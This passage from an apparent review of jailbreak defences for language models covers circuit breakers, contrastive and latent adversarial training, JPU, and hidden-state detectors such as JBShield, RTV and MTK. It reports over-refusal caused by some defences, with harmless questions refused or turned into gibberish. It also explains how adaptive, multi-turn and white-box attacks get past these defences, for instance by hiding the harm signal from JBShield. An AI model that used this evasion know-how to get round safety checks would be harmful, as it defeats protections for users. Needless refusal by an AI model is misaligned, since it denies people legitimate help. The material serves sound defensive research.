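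In a Mistral model, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate over the ten tests from 76.7% to 9.8%. Zou and colleagues compared it with another Mistral model, whose developers had trained it specifically against optimised gibberish. That model resisted gibberish slightly better, with an attack success rate of 7.8% compared with 11.2%, but its average over the ten tests was 31.7%. It also scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, while the model with circuit breakers scored 7.53. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the argument that training against one attack gives limited protection against others.

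The method also worked outside ordinary chat. In a model that accepts images, it cut the success rate of attacks that used deliberately altered images from 91.0% to 14.3%. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 access to software tools and 100 requests to misuse them. When they forced the model to begin its reply by calling a tool, it carried out 82% of the requests without circuit breakers and 14% with them.

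The range of harms that a developer specifies also affects how well circuit breakers protect a model. Zou and colleagues divided the circuit breaker set into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model was best protected against the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, gave more protection against the other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Harmful hidden states therefore seem to have much in common, but not enough for training on one category to protect fully against the others.

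Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data to stop an answer when any token looks harmful, and set them to raise about as many false alarms as the circuit breakers. Over five tests on Llama 3, the average attack success rate was 32.6% with no defence, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Reading the hidden states provided most of the benefit of retraining them, although the attackers in this comparison didn't know about the probe.

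These tests were harder than most because they included two white-box attacks, and some of the attacks optimised their input for the model under test. But the attacks were all general-purpose, and Zou and colleagues describe none that they designed around the rerouting loss. They also limit their claims to conversations with a single request.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Circuit breakers made Llama 3 refuse more harmless requests, a drawback that didn't show up in its MT-Bench score. Zou and colleagues gave the models 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 3 refused 2.2% of them before the training and 6.2% afterwards. The researchers considered this acceptable, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

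The increase was much larger on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post by Thompson and Sklar, reports that refusals there rose from 4% to 38.5%. The two results are compatible because ordinary users seldom mention crime or weapons. XSTest isn't a reliable measure of the increase, because its questions were in the retain set.

Testers who attacked the model by hand for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) noticed a similar sensitivity. One reported that the model with circuit breakers broke down only at certain terms. Another complained that even a question such as "what do doctors do?" could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. These are impressions from a few people, but they suggest that the training tied the disruption partly to words that accompany harm,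 which would be another rigid heuristic, this time in the model's hidden states.

The model can't be reacting to words alone. Zou and colleagues translated the HarmBench requests into six languages, including Mandarin and Zulu, and the attack success rate was between 2.9% and 5.0% in each. A model that reacted only to English words would have done worse.

The OR-Bench result suggests that some of the fall from 38.1% to 3.8% came from greater caution in general rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. One can argue that the result matters little, because many OR-Bench prompts mention something alarming for no good reason and few people would write them.

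### Attackers who can see the weights

In the original tests, the white-box attack on the input vectors succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used a stronger attack of the same kind and reached 100%. Part of the difference arises because they counted an attack as successful if any of 20 answers was harmful. Without this counting rule, the rate was 51.7%, still more than five times the original figure.

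Schwinn and Geisler point out that the weakness isn't specific to circuit breakers, since the attack also succeeded every time on three models without them. They consider the attack mainly relevant to open-weight models, but useful elsewhere for checking surprisingly good results.

Attackers don't always need that kind of access. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences in 2025, and their adaptive attack reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

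Some objections to such retests are reasonable. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* also reports successful white-box attacks, but it describes its investigation as brief. A few successes prove that a weakness exists, but they don't show how often an attacker would succeed or how much effort it would take. A defence may still be useful if it makes each harmful answer take several times more effort to obtain. However, a determined attacker may need only one working attack, and others can copy it.

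The quality of the harmful answers matters too. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tried a white-box attack on the input vectors with 41 HarmBench requests, using six settings per request and keeping the most harmful answer. HarmBench's own judge program counted 90.24% of the attacks on circuit breakers as successful, but StrongREJECT's judge, which grades how harmful each answer is, counted only 29.27%. For the original Llama 3, the figures were 100% and 90.24%. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench's judge tends to react to the beginning of an answer even if the rest is incoherent, which is often the case with circuit breakers.

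Under the stricter judge, the circuit breakers still stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that worked on the original model. This doesn't fully counter Schwinn and Geisler's result. They also used HarmBench's judge, but they read 20 answers from each of two models and found only one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful.

### Conversations with several messages

An attacker with only a chat window can still spread a request over several messages. Li and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3. The testers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours listed in HarmBench. They saw only the model's text, and each had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. An attack counted as successful only if a second person and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

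The table compares their results with those of six automated attacks. In the automated column, a behaviour counts as obtained if any of the six attacks worked. Cygnet is a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other changes to the hidden states. Gray Swan, the company behind circuit breakers, developed Cygnet and provided its automated figure. Latent adversarial training is a separate method, described below.

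| Defence | Automated attacks | Human conversations | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |

Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers did, but it did worse against human attackers. Results from automated attacks are therefore a poor guide even to which of two defences is stronger. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message.

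Li and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated attacks too directly. People cost far more than software, and their skill varies. The testers could also send several messages and change how randomly the model chose its words. More importantly, they didn't attack an undefended Llama 3, so the 51.7% doesn't show how much the circuit breakers helped.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) made that comparison for an automated attack in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They chose ten harmful goals and ran 20 conversations for each, in which an attacking model moved gradually from innocent questions towards the goal. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against Llama 3 and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. With at most 200 conversations per model, some of this difference could be due to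 chance. The effect also varied greatly between goals. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another.

#### The same answer with different hidden states

Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined why the circuit breakers had so little effect. They took five successful conversations that they had conducted by hand, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how much of the conversation came before it. They trained a probe on Zou and colleagues' two datasets and used it to classify each word of the answer as harmful or harmless from its hidden states. On single-message examples, the probe was right more than 99% of the time.

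The share of words that the probe classified as harmful generally fell as the researchers restored more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came when they restored the first earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share rose sharply. The words of the answer were identical each time, so only the context could have changed their hidden states.

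This is direct evidence against the claim that the hidden states behind a harmful output don't depend on the attack. Circuit-breaker training had trained the model to disrupt the hidden states that harmful text produces after a direct request or with no request. After a series of innocent-looking questions, the same text produced hidden states closer to those of ordinary conversation, which the retain loss had trained the model to preserve.

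The number of messages mattered less than their content. When the researchers gave the model a whole conversation as one message, its hidden states were almost the same. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful in some cases but had little effect in others.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have responded to something other than harm. It was trained on short exchanges, so the style or length of a long conversation could have affected its output. They also studied only one type of attack, and one of the five conversations didn't show the usual drop. Whatever the probe measured, a defence trained on single exchanges failed to carry over to longer ones, and adding long harmful conversations to the circuit breaker set would be an obvious remedy to test.

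### Later methods

#### Representation bending and contrastive training

The rerouting loss treats each harmful hidden state separately and only requires it to move away from where it was. It does not bring harmful hidden states together or keep them apart from harmless ones in the retrained model. Representation bending, a 2025 method, uses straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity and also pulls the new harmful hidden states towards one another. According to Simko and colleagues, it is difficult to train because distance can grow without limit, so the developer has to stop training at the right time.

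Simko and colleagues pursue both aims with contrastive training, a technique that compares distances instead of fixing them. For a harmful text, their loss is

max(0, d(h_new, average harmful) − d(h_new, h_old) + m),

where d is a distance, "average harmful" is the mean of the new harmful hidden states in the batch, and m is a margin. Suppose a new hidden state is 2 units from that average and 5 from its old position, and the margin is 4. The loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. It reaches zero once the hidden state is at least 4 units closer to the average than to its old position, so the training has no reason to push it further.

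A second loss term, for harmless text, keeps each hidden state close to its original position and far from the average hidden state for harmful text. A third term keeps the model's next-token probabilities for harmless text near their original values.

In one version, Simko and colleagues also search for difficult training examples. A model refuses most plain harmful requests, so its hidden states on those requests reveal little about what a successful jailbreak would produce. They therefore train a small extra module that changes the hidden states to bring out harmful answers, and they train the model to resist it. They have to retrain the module from time to time as the model improves.

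The table shows results for Llama 3 on the same 41 requests as before, along with accuracy on a test of grade-school maths.

| Model | Attack success, HarmBench judge | Attack success, StrongREJECT judge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.00% | 90.24% | 75.36% |
| Circuit breakers | 90.24% | 29.27% | 75.44% |
| Representation bending | 73.17% | 39.02% | 49.05% |
| Contrastive training | 65.85% | 12.20% | 74.30% |
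| Contrastive training with difficult examples | 75.61% | 4.88% | 74.91% |

The choice of judge changes the ranking. Representation bending did better than circuit breakers according to one judge and worse according to the other, and the same is true of the difficult examples in contrastive training. The samples are also small. The last two figures in the StrongREJECT column correspond to five and two requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

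Which defence did better also depended on the attack's settings. With one group of settings, the attack succeeded 20% of the time against representation bending and 2% of the time against circuit breakers. With another, it succeeded 2% and 12% of the time, respectively. Testing only one group would have missed this reversal.

Representation bending damaged the model's other abilities the most. Besides the loss in maths, the model's score for written answers on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 46.39% to 2.08%. Contrastive training largely avoided this damage, but it takes up to 12 hours, compared with 20 minutes for circuit breakers. It also protected Mistral less well than Llama 3. Simko and colleagues' main tests of usefulness don't include harmless requests that sound harmful, so they don't show whether contrastive training reduces the over-refusal seen with circuit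 breakers.

#### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training relies entirely on the idea behind those difficult examples. It disturbs the model's hidden states to encourage a harmful answer, and the model learns to behave safely anyway.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, tested a model trained this way. Their program searches through the model's possible answers to a prompt for a harmful one, ignoring those that are too improbable, whereas an ordinary test checks only one or a few answers. The program spent up to ten minutes on each of 128 harmful prompts.

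With the model's usual settings, the program found no jailbreaks. When any of the five most probable tokens could be drawn at each step, it found jailbreaks for three of the 128 prompts (2.34%). For an ordinary Llama 3.1 model, it found them for 24.2% of prompts with the usual settings and for more than 90% when drawing from the top five tokens. Latent adversarial training therefore seems to protect much more of an answer than its first few words.

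However, the search didn't alter the prompts, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks that do. Li and colleagues' testers got past the same type of defence for 75.4% of behaviours. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove a model is safe either, because it may run out of time, as it did on 41% to 70% of prompts for the ordinary models.

#### JPU

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, start from unlearning, which is retraining a model to remove particular knowledge or abilities. In a model that had already unlearned harmful answers, they traced which weights mattered most during successful jailbreaks. In the middle layers, these overlapped very little with the weights that mattered for plain harmful requests, which the unlearning had targeted. In the later layers, the two sets of pathways converged and led to the same harmful output. The jailbreaks apparently bypassed the part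 of the model that the unlearning had changed.

JPU, short for Jailbreak Path Unlearning, looks for such routes repeatedly during training. It keeps a store of jailbreak prompts, selects those that the current model doesn't refuse, and creates variations of them. It then estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the logit for "Sure", a common opening for a harmful answer:

contribution = |weight| × |activation × gradient|.

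The activation is the signal passing through the connection, and the gradient measures how strongly a small change in that signal would affect the logit. With a weight of 0.5, an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, the contribution is 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. JPU subtracts the connection's contribution on harmless prompts and selects the connections with the largest differences. It retrains only these connections, to make refusals more likely and move the hidden states towards those of safe answers. A separate loss preserves the model's answers to harmless prompts.

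The method lacks two of the advantages of circuit breakers. It learns from known attacks, which circuit breakers were supposed to make unnecessary, and it uses the first word of the answer to find its pathways.

Wang and colleagues compared the defences on a mixture of 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six methods.

| Model and measure | Original | Circuit breakers | JPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, attack success | 21.15% | 11.15% | 4.44% |
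| Llama 2, harmless XSTest questions refused | 28.80% | 29.78% | 22.40% |
| Llama 3, attack success | 16.43% | 14.80% | 12.20% |
| Llama 3, harmless XSTest questions refused | 3.20% | 5.56% | 1.60% |

JPU was clearly better than circuit breakers on Llama 2, but neither defence did much on Llama 3. Circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3 by less than two percentage points, although they had reduced it by nine-tenths in the original tests on the same kind of model. Those tests used different attacks, which is further evidence that the protection depends on the attack. JPU may also have an advantage in this comparison, because it trains on jailbreak prompts and the test consists of them.

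The model resisted jailbreaks less well when Wang and colleagues trained it on a fixed store of jailbreaks rather than one they kept updating, even when the fixed store contained every type of attack they had prepared. They acknowledge that the store covers only attacks made through the wording of a prompt, and suggest adding attacks that use optimisation or change the model's weights.

### Whether the training removes a capability or hides it

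A model trained with circuit breakers can still produce harmful outputs, although Zou and colleagues describe the method as removing that ability. In the multi-message tests, the model wrote complete harmful answers without any further training. The training gives little reason to expect the ability to disappear, because it changes the hidden states that certain texts produce, and the retain loss preserves as much as possible of everything else. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.6% to 65.0%, so the model probably still has the knowledge of chemistry and biology behind many harmful answers.

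The same question arises for unlearning, which is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Circuit breakers grew out of an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes the hidden states for hazardous subjects towards a random direction. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3, and the model did much worse on multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. This result alone would suggest that the knowledge was gone.

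Their testers then tried to get answers to 43 such questions in open conversation. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The simplest explanation is that RMU had blocked the usual route to much of this knowledge but left it in the weights, though some answers might have come from clues in the testers' messages or from the model working them out from related knowledge.

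Recovering it was still harder than getting an ordinary harmful answer. The testers spent a total of 240 hours on the questions, and each success took 20.5 minutes on average. They had no technical background in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker may need that background to recover highly technical knowledge.

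## JBShield and other detectors that read hidden states

A detector checks whether a prompt's hidden states look like those of a jailbreak. If they do, the software can block the prompt or correct the hidden states before the model answers. Unlike circuit breakers, which change what a model computes when it writes harmful text, a detector leaves the model unchanged. The check adds little time because the model computes the hidden states anyway, whereas a guard model has to process the text separately.

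JBShield is a 2025 detector that reads a model's hidden states. Its designers tested it against adaptive attacks and found it very robust, but a second team then attacked it again and found that it was not.

### How JBShield works

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model still recognises the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that something else in the prompt makes it comply. The detector therefore looks for two signals, one of harmful content and one of a jailbreak.

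JBShield finds the harm direction by randomly pairing 30 harmless prompts with 30 plainly harmful ones and subtracting their hidden states at the last token. It then computes the single direction that best accounts for all 30 differences. This direction is closely related to the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states of the two kinds of prompt. The same calculation with 30 jailbreaks and 30 plainly harmful prompts gives the jailbreak direction. Each direction comes from the layer where the hidden states of the two sets of prompts differ most.

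To interpret the directions, the researchers found the words in the model's vocabulary that best matched each one. In a Mistral model, the harm direction matched "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction matched "sure" and "yes" for some attacks, and "character" and "persona" for role-play attacks. These words fit the researchers' account, but the lists also contained fragments with no obvious meaning, such as "plaat" and "bekan".

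For a new prompt with hidden state h, JBShield computes two cosine similarities:

harm score = cos(h − average harmless prompt, harm direction)

jailbreak score = cos(h − average harmful prompt, jailbreak direction)

JBShield raises an alarm only if both scores reach their thresholds. In the example below, each hidden state has two numbers. The hidden states of the harmless prompts average (0, 0), and those of the plainly harmful prompts average (4, 0). The harm direction is (1, 0), the jailbreak direction is (0, 1), and both thresholds are 0.5.

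| Prompt | Hidden state | Harm score | Jailbreak score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Harmless role-play | (0, 3) | 0.00 | 0.60 | No |
| Ordinary jailbreak | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Jailbreak with a weak harm signal | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.71 | No |

The detector does not flag the plain harmful request because the model should refuse it without help. The last prompt is the dangerous one because it may get a harmful answer without being flagged.

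When JBShield flags a prompt, it corrects the hidden states instead of sending a stock refusal:

new h = h + a × harm direction (in the harm layer)

new h = h − b × jailbreak direction (in the jailbreak layer)

Here a is the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the harm direction, and b is the average gap between jailbreaks and plainly harmful prompts along the jailbreak direction. If the jailbreaks in the example average (4, 3), then a = 4 and b = 3. The correction moves the flagged prompt from (4, 3) to (8, 0), where it resembles a very harmful request with no jailbreak. The model should then generate its own refusal.

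### What requiring both signals costs

Requiring both signals reduces false alarms. If each signal independently fired on 10% of harmless prompts, both would fire on only 1%. Requiring both would also miss a few more jailbreaks. If each signal independently caught 95% of jailbreaks, about 90% would trigger both.

This arithmetic assumes that the misses happen by chance. An attacker who knows the rule can evade detection by hiding either signal. A detector that flagged prompts with either signal would force the attacker to hide both, but it would also flag 19% of harmless prompts in the same example, including many innocent role-plays.

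Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on 850 role-play jailbreaks, replacing the harmful request in each with a harmless one so that only the jailbreak signal should have fired. JBShield correctly let through 91% to 97% of these prompts on three models. On Mistral and the larger of two Vicuna models, it let through only 19%.

In those two models, the harm signal evidently responds to something besides harm. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and HEx-PHI and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the signal may be responding to other differences between these collections. The same kind of mismatch can bias a refusal direction.

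The rule also works only if the harm signal stays high during a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues found that it stays high for some jailbreaks, but Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks weakened it in most of the models they tested. Some jailbreaks may therefore fall close to the harm threshold even if nobody designed them to evade JBShield.

### From 0% to 53.4%

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models against nine known attacks. It classified 95% of prompts correctly on average, and its correction cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The weakest result was on Mistral, where 10% of attacks still succeeded. The correction lowered MMLU scores by less than 2%. In the same tests, SafeDecoding left attack success rates of 10% on the smaller Vicuna model, 45% on Llama 3 and 72% on Mistral.

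However, JBShield learned its jailbreak direction for each attack from 30 examples of that attack, so a defender would have to know which attack to expect. On Mistral, when the researchers calibrated JBShield on one attack and tested it on another, its accuracy usually stayed above 84%. But for one attack, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of jailbreaks caught, fell below 0.2 out of 1.

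The designers also adapted three attacks to the defence and produced 50 prompts per model with each. None succeeded on Llama 3. The highest rates on the other models were 18% on the smaller Vicuna and 14% on Mistral. (The paper gives one attack's average over the five models as 0.4%, but the results for the individual models average 3.6%.)

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test on Llama 3 in May 2026. They note that the original paper does not describe its adaptive attacks in detail and that they could find no public code for them. Their own attack, which had white-box access to the model and the detector, succeeded 53.4% of the time in its best configuration and 46.2% on average across five. An attack that ignored the detector and only tried to weaken the model's refusals succeeded at most 6.1% of the time.

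The successful prompts exploited the two-signal rule. In the best configuration, the jailbreak score passed its threshold for every prompt, but the harm score never did. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt still left the attack with a success rate of 43.6% to 64.1%.

The attack succeeded against the correction step up to 30.7% of the time with the original calibration. According to Derya and Sunar, the rate is lower because each half of the correction depends only on its own signal. A prompt that hides its harm can therefore still lose some of its jailbreak effect.

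The 53.4% success rate covers only the 88 prompts that the attack produced for 100 requests, so the attacker got harmful answers to about 47 of the 100. Zhang and colleagues describe their adaptive test as a test of the detector in one place and of the correction in another, so it may be fairer to compare the 0% with 30.7% than with 53.4%. Differences in the requests explain little of the gap between the two tests, because the new attack still succeeded 48.4% of the time on requests from JBShield's own test set.

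### RTV: checking for consistency across layers

Derya and Sunar then looked at the same prompts in other layers. Harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones mostly stayed on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction. The adapted jailbreaks were near zero at layer 18 but had moved towards the harmful prompts by layer 32, the model's last. The attack had made the prompts look less harmful in one layer but did not control how later layers processed them.

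Their replacement detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for this kind of inconsistency. It measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction in three layers and at the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint f. RTV then computes how unusual the fingerprint is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

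Here μ is the average fingerprint of a group of ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how much each number varies and which numbers tend to vary together. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.4 in each of two layers, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the layers. A prompt at (0.5, 0.5) has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt at (0.5, 0.3) is just as far from 0.4 in each layer, but its distance is about 4.5 because one number is above average and the other is below, which is rare when the layers are so strongly correlated.

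RTV measures a prompt's distance from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if both distances are too large. Like JBShield, it lets most plainly harmful requests pass because the model should refuse them. Derya and Sunar set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary prompts, harmless or plainly harmful, would exceed it. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, and 20 harmless and 20 plainly harmful prompts were enough to catch at least 97% of the adapted attacks.

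RTV's AUROC against the attack that had beaten JBShield was 0.99. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen jailbreak higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RTV caught all 164 adapted prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%.

These results make RTV look somewhat better than it is, because Derya and Sunar designed it after studying the same attack. They also don't show that RTV works because it compares layers. A version that used only layer 18 also had an AUROC of 0.99, and it caught 97.6% of the prompts.

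A more informative test used attacks adapted to RTV. Derya and Sunar gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold, and tried two attacks on 100 requests each. The better one succeeded 7% of the time and needed about 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. The attacks weakened the model's refusals in about 95% of cases, but they rarely kept the fingerprint normal as well. Derya and Sunar think the two goals conflict because weakening refusal changes the measurements that RTV monitors.

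Each attempt had to stop after 600 steps, and most came close to that limit, so an attacker allowed more steps might do better. But the successful attempts needed only 181 steps on average, which suggests that a few requests were easy and that more steps might not help much with the rest.

RTV misses many readable jailbreaks, and Derya and Sunar tested it only on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. It caught 58% of the fluent jailbreaks that another language model had written and refined, while JBShield classified 77% of prompts correctly in its own test of that attack. On another readable attack, RTV caught 72% of the jailbreaks and JBShield classified 97% of prompts correctly. The comparison favours JBShield, which had learned from examples of each attack while RTV had not, but a defender would still want to stop the prompts that RTV missed.

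Derya and Sunar also leave open what would happen if an attacker could change the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words. They cite earlier work in which such attackers got past detectors that applied the Mahalanobis distance to raw hidden states.

### HiddenDetect and other detectors under attack

A June 2026 study by a different team, the Zhang and colleagues who defined the evasion rate, suggests that the weakness extends beyond JBShield and its two-signal rule. They adapted attacks to four other detectors on Llama 2 and Vicuna, with white-box access and full knowledge of each detector.

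One of the four was *HiddenDetect* (2025), a training-free method for models that accept images as well as text. It builds a refusal vector from words such as "sorry" and measures how closely the last token's hidden states match that vector in selected layers. In one such model, harmful and harmless inputs separated best in layers 22 to 24, but in the final layer many harmful inputs again matched the refusal vector less closely than harmless ones did.

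The evasion rates below count prompts that worked and went undetected, with each detector set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Detector | What it checks | Evasion rate, Llama 2 | Evasion rate, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal vector | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| SaP | Whether a hidden state lies inside a learned safe region | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| HSF | The output of a small classifier on the last layer | 0.48 | 0.90 |
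| GradSafe | The model's gradients | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| MTK | How a prompt's neighbours change through the layers | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On Vicuna, the first four detectors caught none of the adapted prompts. On Llama 2, HSF did best of the four, catching 28%. Zhang and colleagues say the detectors fail because each reduces a prompt to a fixed set of measurements, which an attacker can target while the rest of the model's computation can still produce a harmful answer.

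GradSafe has the same weakness even though it doesn't read hidden states. RTV also uses a fixed set of measurements, but Derya and Sunar found it much harder to evade, so the choice of measurements seems to matter too.

### MTK: following a prompt's neighbours

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) is Zhang and colleagues' own detector. It compares each new prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. In every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, then records the average rank of the ten closest harmless prompts.

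Suppose the five nearest reference prompts in some layer are, in order, harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful and harmless, and MTK averages the positions of only the two closest harmless ones. Those positions are 3 and 5, so the average is 4. If the two nearest prompts had both been harmless, the average would have been 1.5. A low average therefore means that the prompt has harmless prompts among its nearest neighbours.

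Repeating this in every layer gives a sequence of numbers. For a harmless prompt, the numbers should stay low in all layers. Jailbreaks tend to shift position between layers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, they were closer to the harmful prompts in the middle layers and moved towards the harmless ones after about layer 22. A standard outlier detector, trained only on the sequences from harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences.

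MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 against ten known attacks on four models. It scored best of the eight detectors compared in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. MTK can be trained without any jailbreak examples, and the comparison excluded JBShield because it requires them.

Under adaptive attack, MTK caught 85% of the prompts on Vicuna and 76% on Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues also tried three kinds of adapted attack on Llama 2, each with nine settings. Across these settings, the detection rate averaged 85% and the evasion rate never exceeded 0.19. The average overstates MTK's strength because in many settings the attack no longer jailbroke the model, and catching prompts that don't work is of little use. The highest evasion rate is a better guide, and it is still far below the rates for the other four detectors.

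A more basic reason for caution is that the tests may have missed a weakness. An attacker normally improves a prompt by calculating how small changes would affect the detector's score. That calculation isn't possible with MTK because it uses positions in a ranking, which don't change smoothly, so Zhang and colleagues had to attack a substitute for the real score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warned in 2018 that image defences could look strong for this reason. A better substitute might reveal a weakness, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could defeat the method.

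It also matters who ran the tests, because designers have less reason to keep looking for attacks on their own detector than on a rival's. JBShield's designers found no successful adaptive attack on Llama 3, but a competing detector's designers found one that worked about half the time. MTK's designers ran both the tests that the other four detectors failed and the one that MTK passed. High attack success rates are convincing whoever reports them, because a working attack proves that the weakness exists. The low rates for RTV and MTK are only minimum figures until outsiders have tried as hard to break those detectors.

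### False alarms on pseudo-harmful prompts

Detectors that read hidden states might cope well with harmless requests that sound dangerous, because hidden states contain more than the words of a prompt. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless prompts in their test with pseudo-harmful ones from OR-Bench. They also retrained the detectors with some of these prompts labelled as harmless. The jailbreaks in this test came from a known attack that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

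| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Pseudo-harmful prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught after retraining | Pseudo-harmful prompts flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues write that most detectors raised far more false alarms on pseudo-harmful prompts. Among the detectors that read hidden states, only HSF did. HiddenDetect's false-alarm rate barely changed, and SaP's fell slightly. A defence that asks a separate language model to judge the prompt did worst, flagging 55% of the pseudo-harmful prompts, so reading text does not prevent false alarms.

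Retraining reduced false alarms but also made the detectors miss more jailbreaks. SaP lost almost half its detections. This suggests that its measurements couldn't separate the two kinds of prompt well, and that the new examples mostly made it less likely to raise any alarm.

The test was easier than it could have been because Zhang and colleagues used only prompts that the model did not refuse. They argue that a detector that reads the model's hidden states could hardly label a prompt as harmless if the model already treats it as harmful. That is reasonable, but the results therefore don't cover the prompts that such detectors are most likely to misclassify. MTK also had an advantage, since 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench.

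False alarms were a more serious problem in models that accept images. HiddenDetect flagged 23.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking inputs in one such model and 11.5% in another. MTK flagged 1.4% and 7.3% of them. A detector's false alarm rate therefore depends on the model as well as the method, as it did for JBShield with the harmless role-plays.

Even a low false positive rate may be too high in practice, because jailbreaks are rare. MTK caught 74% of the jailbreaks from one known attack at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 19% at a rate of 0.1%. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak, most alarms would be false at either setting.

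### Reading the whole prompt or the growing answer

Most of these detectors read hidden states at the end of the prompt, where a jailbreak has had the most opportunity to suppress refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026) looks elsewhere using causal tracing, which changes hidden states at particular layers and tokens to see which ones affect the answer. Refusal left a sparse pattern across the middle layers and some of the prompt's tokens, and this pattern often remained even when an attack had suppressed the refusal signal at the end.

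SALO, the detector in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, searches for this pattern in the hidden states from a selected range of layers. The paper reports better detection of several kinds of attack on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. The threshold allows a false positive rate of 10% on XSTest, which is high, but XSTest questions are more likely to trigger false alarms than everyday instructions.

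The paper treats SALO's success as further evidence that jailbreaks suppress the expression of refusal without removing the underlying signal. The causal tracing is better evidence, because a detector can succeed by picking up any trace an attack leaves, even one unrelated to refusal. The paper also examines adaptive attacks and encoded inputs as part of its account of the method's limits.

TrajGuard checks hidden states after the model has begun to answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states for jailbreak prompts often looked harmless at the end of the prompt, but moved towards those of harmful instructions as the model wrote its answer. This happened almost immediately on Vicuna but took more than 37 tokens on Llama 2. The finding fits the argument for circuit breakers, that harmful answers vary much less than the prompts that produce them.

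At each token, TrajGuard measures the distance from the hidden state to a group of harmless instructions and subtracts the distance to a group of harmful ones. It averages this difference over eight layers and the last eight tokens, then combines the result with the previous score:

new score = 0.2 × current average + 0.8 × previous score

If the previous score is 1 and the current average is 3, the new score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so one odd token has little effect. When the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the software pauses the answer and asks the model itself to judge whether the text so far is safe. If the model judges it safe, the score returns to zero and the answer continues.

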